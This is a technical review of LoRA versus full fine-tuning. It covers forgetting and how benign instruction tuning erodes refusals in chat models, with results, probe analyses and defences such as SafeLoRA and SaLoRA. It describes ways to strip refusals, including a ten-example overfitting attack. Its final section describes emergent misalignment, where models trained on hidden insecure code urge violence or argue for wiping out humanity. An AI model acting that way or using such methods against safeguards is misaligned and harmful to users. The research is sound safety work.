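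Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for how strong an update must be before an intruder appears in a given matrix. The formula needs only the singular values of the original matrix and the strength of the adapter, and its estimate was within a factor of two of the true threshold in 82% of cases. They then scaled trained adapters up and down and measured perplexity, a form of prediction error, on Wikipedia text. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 7.2 at normal strength to 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times normal strength. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity began to rise had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the typical strength at which intruders appeared.

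Full fine-tuning produces no intruders because its widely spread changes stay far below the threshold in every layer. Whether LoRA produces them depends heavily on the starting model. Among rank-256 adapters trained with the same recipe, none of the matrices in OLMo 2 had intruders at normal strength, compared with 8 to 17% in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and 91% in Mistral 7B.

Intruders may add up when a model learns one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment on BERT, another small model. Average forgetting was 0.6%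 with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But final accuracy averaged 59.5% with LoRA and 64.5% with full fine-tuning, so the LoRA model had less accuracy to lose.

### Giving full fine-tuning a lower learning rate

Most comparisons choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. This is fair if only the new task matters, but it can make full fine-tuning look more destructive than it has to be. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B and mathematics instructions, and kept the results from many learning rates and stages of training. At the best learning rate for each method, LoRA again learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. But for any LoRA model in the full set of results, there was a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

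They got this result with AdamW, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) used to pretrain Llama 2. Other optimizers did worse. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) similarly reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when the optimizer was Muon, which is newer and was not used to pretrain Llama 2. Biderman and colleagues used a third optimizer, LionW, which could also have affected their comparison.

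Lower learning rates help in other settings too. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Lowering both the learning rate and the batch size reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points, but it also reduced forgetting on a set of older abilities by 9.27 points. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained tiny models first on English and then on Spanish, until all had reached the same error on Spanish. Those trained at lower rates had forgotten less English, although each further reduction helped less. The learning rate therefore affects how much a model forgets for the same gain on the new task, as well as how far the training gets.

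Using the same learning rate for both methods can also remove LoRA's advantage. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned the answers to 168 new MMLU questions with each method. It forgot the answers to 188 others with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it forgot 264 with full fine-tuning and 286 with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods, and suggests that translation requires a smaller change to the model than code does.

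The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning when the adapter has enough capacity for the data, covers the MLP layers and is trained at a suitable learning rate. This includes reinforcement learning and most instruction tuning, though a difficult subject such as code may need a rank of 256. Full fine-tuning learns more from billions of tokens of raw text, and the runs on raw mathematics suggest that it can do so without forgetting more than LoRA.

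LoRA's usual advantage in retention seems to come mainly from changing the model less, which full fine-tuning can also achieve with a lower learning rate. The best evidence that LoRA offers more than this comes from training on code instructions, where it matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and kept 18.5 points more of the old ones. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on code only with GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, and full fine-tuning again had the better trade-off between learning and retention. Repeating the Llama 2 code runs with several lower learning rates for full fine-tuning would show how much of the 18.5-point gap is due to LoRA itself.

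## Harmless instruction data and the loss of refusals

Most of the studies comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning started from base models, which rarely refuse requests even before fine-tuning. Many users instead fine-tune a finished chat model on ordinary requests and helpful answers. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether two such models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, still refused harmful requests after this kind of fine-tuning. Both refused much less often, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data reduced refusals far more.

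### One pass through Alpaca or Dolly

The two main datasets were Alpaca, which has 52,000 examples generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, which has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. Qi and colleagues first removed the safety-related examples they found, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. The results therefore show what happens when a user makes no effort to include safety data, and the complete Alpaca set might do less damage.

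The test has 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies rated 5, which fully carry out the request. The table shows this rate before and after one epoch (one pass through the data).

| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
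| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

*The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.*

The Llama runs used full fine-tuning. OpenAI ran the GPT-3.5 training on its own computers and let users choose only the number of epochs.

GPT-4 agreed fairly well with human raters on whether a reply was harmful, but the measured loss of refusals depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, Qi and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase. After training on Alpaca, 20.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 5.2% of Llama's counted as harmful.

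GPT-3.5 Turbo also became a worse assistant in general after training on Alpaca. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality marked out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68.

### Learning rate, batch size and LoRA

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama run on Alpaca with two learning rates and four batch sizes. These are the resulting harmfulness rates:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
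| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the damage. Smaller batches also made it worse, perhaps because they mean more updates per epoch (about 3,100 with batches of 16 and 390 with batches of 128). Training for more epochs did not make it worse. After one, three and five epochs, the rate of harmful answers was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% for Llama and 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

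Batch size also affects their comparison of full fine-tuning with methods that train fewer parameters. On Alpaca, Llama's harmfulness rate reached 25.2% with LoRA, 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with prefix tuning. (The last two keep the weights fixed and train extra vectors that the attention layers use.) Full fine-tuning reached only 16.1%, but the other three methods used batches of 16. With batches of that size, full fine-tuning reached 23.6%, which is only about five fewer harmful responses than LoRA out of 330 requests. The learning rates differed as well, so the experiment shows that LoRA doesn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that LoRA makes the problem worse.

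Newer experiments suggest that LoRA often slows the loss of refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. On the same set of requests, now known as HEx-PHI, the harmfulness rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% after full fine-tuning but fell to 2.4% after LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the rate after LoRA reached 44.8%. The full fine-tuning was harsh, though, as it used the higher of the two learning rates above with batches of 20. Even the run on 100 examples cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%.

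### Is it forgetting?

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting of the safety training and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but tested neither.

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on a safety task and a question-answering task, one after the other, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and replying gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. In all nine pairs of tasks, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for question-answering tasks.

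They attribute the difference to how sharply the prediction error on the first task curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. As with merged models, the possible damage grows with this curvature and with the square of the distance moved. Two of the three safety tasks had much higher curvature than the question-answering tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting, as it had in Qi and colleagues' runs.

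This makes forgetting plausible, but none of these tasks measured refusals, and the model had no earlier chat training. Retraining on 5% of the safety data restored nearly all of the original performance, which suggests that the model had kept much of what it had learned.

### A pull towards compliance

The second explanation is that training a model to answer every request weakens its tendency to refuse. If practice at answering were enough by itself, every helpful dataset should have this effect, but in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues found large differences between datasets. They used LoRA to train seven chat models on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, training each model three times per dataset. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by at least 10 percentage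 points in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 with Dolly and 15 with a set of coding instructions. GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions mostly had little effect, though they gave the models just as much practice at answering. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, for which the share rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed a narrower version of the explanation in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026). If a model would refuse a harmless request because it looks suspicious, training on a helpful answer replaces the refusal with compliance, and this change can carry over to harmful requests. They found that this happened only when the model initially had a strong tendency to refuse the training requests and could not fit the answers by learning a superficial exception. Three models trained on such data scored 2.1 to 2.8 on AdvBench, where a judge scored harmfulness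 from 1 to 5.

The experiment shows that training a model towards compliance can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. This effect probably explains little of the loss of refusals after training on ordinary Alpaca, because models refuse few Alpaca requests to begin with. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3% of a sample of them.

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, a cleaned version of Alpaca barely affected safety, with AdvBench scores of 1.00 to 1.13. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' result, since both studies included Llama-3.1-8B. The studies differ in the version of Alpaca, the training settings and how they measured harm, and nobody has shown which of these matters.

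### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

The third explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a model starts its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then compared the chat model's token probabilities with those of its base model throughout harmful answers. The two differed most at the first few tokens and much less later on.

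Starting the base model's reply with a refusal was almost enough to make it appear safe. The model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully by itself, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that standard preference training also acts mainly on the early tokens of a reply, and that presenting the training examples in stages made safety training act more strongly on later tokens too.

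If refusals depend on a few opening tokens, harmless data can disrupt them by teaching the model to begin its answers differently. A chat model tends to open with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in many datasets start directly with the content. The training error is therefore largest on the first tokens, which produce the largest early updates. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these updates also disrupt the openings of refusals.

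Most of the increase in harmfulness came early in training. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates. The rate was 25.5% after more than 600. Fine-tuning on a set of requests for SQL database queries brought the rate to 13.6% after 10 updates and 14.9% at the end.

To test the explanation, they changed the training so that the first five tokens could not move far from the original model's probabilities. Their method multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

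$$w = \frac{2}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

where r is how many times more likely the token has become than it was in the original model. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so once a token is twice as likely as before, its weight falls from 1 to 0.4. After the fifth token, β is 0.1 and the weight is still 0.97. The model can therefore keep learning the body of the answer after its opening has nearly stopped changing.

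They combined this with a warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates. The next table separates the two measures.

| Training | Harmfulness after SAMSum | Harmfulness after SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Warmup only | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| First tokens protected, no warmup | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Both | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Protecting the first tokens worked on its own on the SQL data but had no effect on SAMSum, where the warmup provided almost all of the benefit. These results are stronger evidence that the first few updates cause most of the damage than that the first few tokens are the reason. The warmup didn't reduce task performance in these runs, but it doesn't always preserve refusals. Cao and colleagues also used a short warmup, over the first 3% of training, and most of their runs on general instructions still lost refusals.

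Better evidence that the first tokens matter comes from a model trained to refuse later in its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples. On average, half of the replies in these examples started harmfully and then turned into a refusal. After ordinary training on SAMSum, this model's harmfulness rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model given the same training. Some of that improvement could come simply from the extra safety training.

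### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still represent the difference internally but no longer act on it. Measuring the harmfulness rate doesn't show which has happened. Cao and colleagues tried to find out in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained 120 with LoRA and 18 with full fine-tuning.

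For each original chat model, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these probes to every fine-tuned version without retraining them. A newly trained probe could have found the distinction even if fine-tuning had changed how the model stored it.

They read the activations at two points. One is the last token of the user's request. The other comes slightly later, at the last of the formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each point, they measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

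$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score for harmful} - \text{mean score for harmless}}{\text{typical spread within each group}}$$

The fine-tuned model's d′ divided by the original model's d′ gives the fraction of the separation that remained after fine-tuning. The table shows the range of this fraction across runs in which the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Separation kept at end of request | Separation kept just before answer |
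|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7% → 34–59% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% → 54–84% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | 24.3% → 46–92% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | 1.0% → 12–48% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1% → 13–22% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |

*The third column covers all runs of the model, including those that kept their refusals.*

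Applied at the end of the request, the old probe worked as well as before in all 138 models. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it scored the harmful one higher at least 99.87% of the time, even in the Ministral model that answered 92% of the harmful requests.

Just before the answer, the scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The median separation kept was 0.38 in models that had lost refusals and 0.87 in the others. Models that answered more of the harmful requests kept less separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87. For instance, after training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B still refused to give instructions for robbing a bank, and the request's score hardly changed. After training on Alpaca, the score fell to about halfway between the harmful and harmless averages, and the model began to describe a plan.

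Within each model, activations for the requests it answered had moved further than activations for those it still refused. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning simply disturbs every activation at that point. Some general disturbance does occur, since a probe for request length, an irrelevant property, also lost part of its separation there.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of requests, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources and may differ in style. On requests from other sources, models that had lost refusals kept a median of 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. A probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

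Guo and colleagues attempted a causal test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Signs of a refusal still built up across the layers of the fine-tuned model, but signs of compliance grew stronger and outweighed them. They then copied the activations after the safer model's last layer into the fine-tuned model, at the point where it generates its first token. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones.

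Their test can't establish their conclusion that the last layer is the main cause of the change. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to token probabilities follow that layer, so copying its output would restore the preference wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that the damage began earlier, since the loss of separation was already visible halfway through the layers in five of their eight models.

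Guo and colleagues also started the model's reply with an apology, which cut its harmfulness rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They take this as evidence that its knowledge of harm had survived. But the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, became just as safe after a similar opening, so the apology may simply make a refusal the natural continuation.

The probe results are therefore the stronger evidence. They suggest that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, though it may have forgotten to refuse them. The change appears just before the answer, which fits the explanation based on first tokens. It is unclear why Alpaca causes this change so much more reliably than GSM8K.

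### Mixing in safety examples

If the model can still distinguish harmful requests, a few examples of refusing them might be enough to restore its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 of these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them. The rate before training was 5.5%, so the best result undid a little under half of the increase. Doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

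Guo and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding safety examples after the harmless training. Ten examples brought the harmfulness rate down to 0% in models trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough for models trained on 5,000. The order may matter, since the 500 safety examples in the mixture made up only about 1% of the data and ordinary answers could counteract them throughout training. The studies also used different models and judges, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from timing.

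The repair mostly left general abilities intact, though one fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. These ability tests don't measure whether a repaired model also refuses harmless requests, which the Polish PLLuM model did more often after its safety training.

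## Safety after LoRA when task accuracy is checked

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate and batch size strongly affected how many refusals a model lost. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that such results mean little unless researchers have a reason for the settings they choose. Developers normally keep the version that scores best on held-out examples of their task, so the safety of that version is what matters in practice.

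They trained LoRA adapters on four chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. One of the five datasets was a cleaned part of Alpaca, which has no standard measure of accuracy. The other four have answers that a program can check:

- GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems.
- ARC, school science questions answered with one letter.
- Science10k, harder science questions answered with written reasoning.
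- BoolQ, questions about a passage answered with "True" or "False".

The adapters had rank 16 or 64 and covered either two attention matrices per layer or all the linear layers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested each model after each of five epochs, using 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. They judged safety mainly with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to label content as safe or unsafe.

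They kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so they applied their principle to only some of the settings a developer has to choose.

### Harmfulness over five epochs

Accuracy rose throughout training in nearly all cases, so the last epoch usually gave the most accurate model. Harmfulness usually rose during the first two epochs and then fell. A study that stopped after one epoch would therefore have found more damage to safety than a developer would find after training for the best accuracy. The table gives the harmfulness rate of the most accurate version in each case.

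| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Both 8B models ended close to where they started, apart from the two high Qwen figures for ARC, which are mostly due to an error by the judge. Only the 1B model became more harmful on average during training. Qwen3 4B began with an unusually high rate, and most of the training lowered it. Changes of one or two points may be due to chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with three random seeds, the share of harmful requests answered differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

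Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why harmfulness falls in the later epochs. When they trained the 1B model on Alpaca, Llama Guard's harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth epochs, but a second judge rated the model as complying with more requests. The model's answers may have become less useful to someone with a harmful aim, without the model going back to refusing.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. Before training, the 1B model scored 19.3% on ARC, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to answer in the required format, so part of its rise to 68.6% came from learning that format.

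### When the judge marks a single letter unsafe

Training on ARC and BoolQ taught some models to answer everything with a letter or a single word. One of the harmful prompts asks for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. After training on BoolQ, a version of Llama 3.1 8B replied only "FALSE", which Llama Guard marked unsafe even though it doesn't help with the request. The original model had begun with a refusal and then offered cleaning tips. Llama Guard marked that reply unsafe too, so both count equally in the harmfulness rate.

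A version of Qwen3 4B trained on ARC answered most of the harmful prompts with single letters, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that this happened because such exchanges differ too much from Llama Guard's training data. Llama Guard also takes the prompt as input, so a harmful prompt may determine the label when the reply contains nothing to assess.

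The model can no longer hold a conversation, but this shows up in the harmfulness rate as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety. They measured coherence using GPT-2's perplexity on the replies, which tends to be higher for incoherent text. Versions of Qwen3 4B whose replies had higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates. Cao and colleagues instead gave their judges a separate label for incoherent text.

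### Refusing and being harmless are different measures

Even when replies are coherent, two judges can disagree because they measure different things. The second judge in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, which comes from SORRY-Bench, one of the four prompt collections, measures compliance by checking whether the reply directly helps with the request. Llama Guard measures harmfulness by checking whether the content falls into a hazard category, such as crime or a violation of privacy. After training on Alpaca, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, so some answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

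For example, when asked for tools that collect email addresses, one of Cao and colleagues' Alpaca models named a few. A judge scoring compliance should count this reply as compliant, but a judge scoring harm could reasonably rate it harmless.

Phrase matching, which counts a reply as harmful if it has no stock refusal phrase, misses refusals that are worded differently. Asked how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, the same Alpaca model declined by saying that it was not recommended. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), phrase matching and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies. Of those, 8,917 contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard. Counting these 8,917 as harmful would add almost 10 points to the harmfulness rate across all 91,090 replies.

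The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on GSM8K, its harmfulness rate was well below the original on SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. Llama Guard judged the responses to both sets.

### SafeLoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a way to restore refusals after LoRA training without more data or training. It needs the weights of both the chat model and its base model, and it treats each adapted layer separately:

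1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The result, V, is the change that instruction and safety training made.
2. Use V to build a matrix C, which favours the directions that this training changed most:

$$C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

3. Multiply the adapter's change, ΔW = BA, by C.
4. Calculate the cosine between ΔW and CΔW. If it is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

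Suppose chat training changed a layer in only one direction, with strength 0.5, so that ‖V‖_F is also 0.5. The adapter's change has size 0.1 in that direction and 1.0 at right angles to it. Multiplying by C removes the part at right angles and scales the other part by 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5, leaving 0.05. The cosine between the old and new changes is about 0.10. This is below 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so with that threshold SafeLoRA would replace the old change with the new one.

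An exact projection would have kept the full 0.1. Hsu and colleagues use C instead because it is about 250 times faster to compute. If chat training spread its change over many directions, C would shrink the adapter's change much more than in this example. SafeLoRA may therefore protect refusals partly by removing most of what the adapter learned in the selected layers.

In their own test, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca. SafeLoRA lowered the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 86.7% to 6.7%. It also lowered the average harm score, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale of 1 to 5, from 2.25 to 1.09. The first measure exaggerates the damage from the Alpaca training. With an average of 2.25, at most 31% of the replies can have scored 5, even if all the others scored 1. So more than half of the replies lacked a refusal phrase but did not fully carry out the request.

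Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to their own adapters. For each of the two 8B models, the next table compares the most accurate version with and without SafeLoRA.

| Training data | Llama accuracy | Llama harmfulness | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5 → 67.8 | 6.9 → 3.2 | 76.8 → 81.6 | 7.0 → 5.9 |
| Science10k | 74.1 → 69.9 | 3.6 → 6.7 | 77.7 → 75.9 | 5.7 → 9.7 |
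| ARC | 85.6 → 85.6 | 6.5 → 5.2 | 91.0 → 91.8 | 35.8 → 18.6 |
| BoolQ | 90.8 → 90.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 | 91.3 → 90.9 | 7.1 → 8.2 |

*All figures are percentages. Each arrow runs from plain LoRA to SafeLoRA.*

For each model, harmfulness fell on two datasets and rose on the other two. SafeLoRA did better on the smaller models, where harmfulness fell clearly in six of eight cases and hardly changed in the other two. The largest drop, from 48.7% to 5.8% for Qwen3 4B on ARC, is hard to interpret because SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent. Much of the drop may have occurred because Llama Guard was no longer classifying single-letter replies.

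Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that SafeLoRA made the Llama models safer but consistently less capable. That description fits the SafeLoRA versions they chose for low harmfulness better than the most accurate ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA version had a harmfulness rate of 2.5% but an accuracy of only 49.7%, up from the original model's 45.9%. That gain is about a sixth of the gain from plain LoRA. The comparison also favours SafeLoRA, because the researchers chose the plain LoRA version for accuracy alone.

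SafeLoRA's threshold also needs tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which instead merges selected layers with those of a safer model, tested SafeLoRA on four model families and searched thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

### Protecting refusals during training

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, apply the restriction during training. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the chat model and record each layer's outputs. The strongest directions in those outputs form a matrix U. SaLoRA then multiplies the adapter's contribution by a fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, which removes its component along those directions. The adapter can still use all other directions to learn the task. Unlike SafeLoRA, SaLoRA doesn't require the base model.

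In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SaLoRA on Llama 3.2 3B. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the model refused 95% of 100 harmful requests with plain LoRA, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with SaLoRA. When the training data included 250 harmful examples, it refused 4% with plain LoRA and 16% with SaLoRA, so SaLoRA offered little protection against deliberate misuse.

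*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small edits to its internal activations. It first finds the directions associated with refusal in the original model, then penalizes each edit during training in proportion to its squared size along those directions. The main test used ten harmful training examples, which is a harsher test than training on harmless data. On the AdvBench requests, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 0.9% with RefusalGuard and 70.5% with LoRA, but its accuracy on GSM8K was also lower with RefusalGuard, at 67.0% compared with 76.0%.

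In the same test, the refusal measure counted 99.2% of the RefusalGuard model's replies as refusals, but 21% of its replies received the highest harm score. These figures can't both be right if a refusal means that the model withheld the harmful content, so the safety result is unclear.

### Why results from 2026 disagree

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 12 harmless datasets. Averaged over the datasets, harmfulness rose from about 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the model and the set of harmful requests. By contrast, in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment, plain LoRA raised Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 82% to 95% and barely changed Qwen3 4B's, which went from 100% to 99%.

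The choice of training data explains some of this. On the HEx-PHI requests, Aliev and colleagues' Llama model rose from 4.0% to 62.0% after training on general instructions from OpenHermes, and to 49.0% after training on Dolly. It rose only to 6.0% after training on mathematics and to 5.3% after training on sorting news articles by topic. Cao and colleagues had also found that general instructions weaken refusals more than narrow tasks do.

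Some of the other increases may be judging errors. Aliev and colleagues used an automatic moderation model to judge replies, and several of their datasets teach multiple-choice answers. After training on one of these, PIQA, the Llama model scored 37.7%, but that figure doesn't separate harmful replies from meaningless ones. Their results for ARC are also inconsistent, with 41.7% on the BeaverTails requests in the main results but 8.6% in a later comparison that apparently uses the same requests.

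Differences between datasets can't explain everything, because the studies also disagree about Alpaca.

| Study | Model | Alpaca examples | How harm was counted | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliev and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 52,000, three epochs | moderation model | 4.0% → 34.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,600 | judge with four labels | 0.7% → at least 34% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | about 50,000 | no refusal phrase | up about 3 points |
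| Li, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 5,000, one epoch | no refusal phrase | 18% → 5% |

The methods used to judge replies probably don't explain why the last two studies found so little harm, since phrase matching usually overstates harm. But phrase matching could explain why refusals seemed to increase in the last study. If the original Llama 3.2 3B declined some requests in unusual words, phrase matching would have counted those refusals as harmful replies, and training may have changed only the wording. The figure for the original model is also uncertain, because the same model refused only 74% of 50 requests in another of Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments.

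The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern either, since Cao and colleagues found a large loss with the fewest examples. The remaining possible explanations are the model and the training settings. Hsu and colleagues and Aliev and colleagues used the same model family and the same harmful requests. In their other experiments, Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices per layer, while Aliev and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on all the linear layers.

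Hsu and colleagues left their Llama 3 result for Alpaca out of the main comparison because training at an appropriate learning rate weakened refusals so little. A higher rate would have weakened them more but also made the model much less useful. A defence can only be shown to work where training has damaged safety, so the published results may overrepresent settings that a developer checking accuracy would reject.

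Training settings can affect safety even when the model and the scoring method stay the same. In another experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only ten harmless questions. They deliberately overfitted Llama 3.2 3B by applying full fine-tuning for ten epochs on one set of answers and twenty epochs on another. Its refusal rate fell from 74% to 6%.

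## Insecure code and broad misbehaviour from small adapters

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a chat model give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions, whereas a loss of refusals shows only when someone makes a harmful request. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, then asked them about unrelated subjects. Some answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. The term "emergent misalignment" now covers any broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example.

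### The insecure-code experiment

The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with replies that contained security holes, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. The replies did not mention the flaws. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and trained open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with rank-32 LoRA on all the linear layers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's service as full fine-tuning, so the GPT-4o result probably did not come from LoRA.

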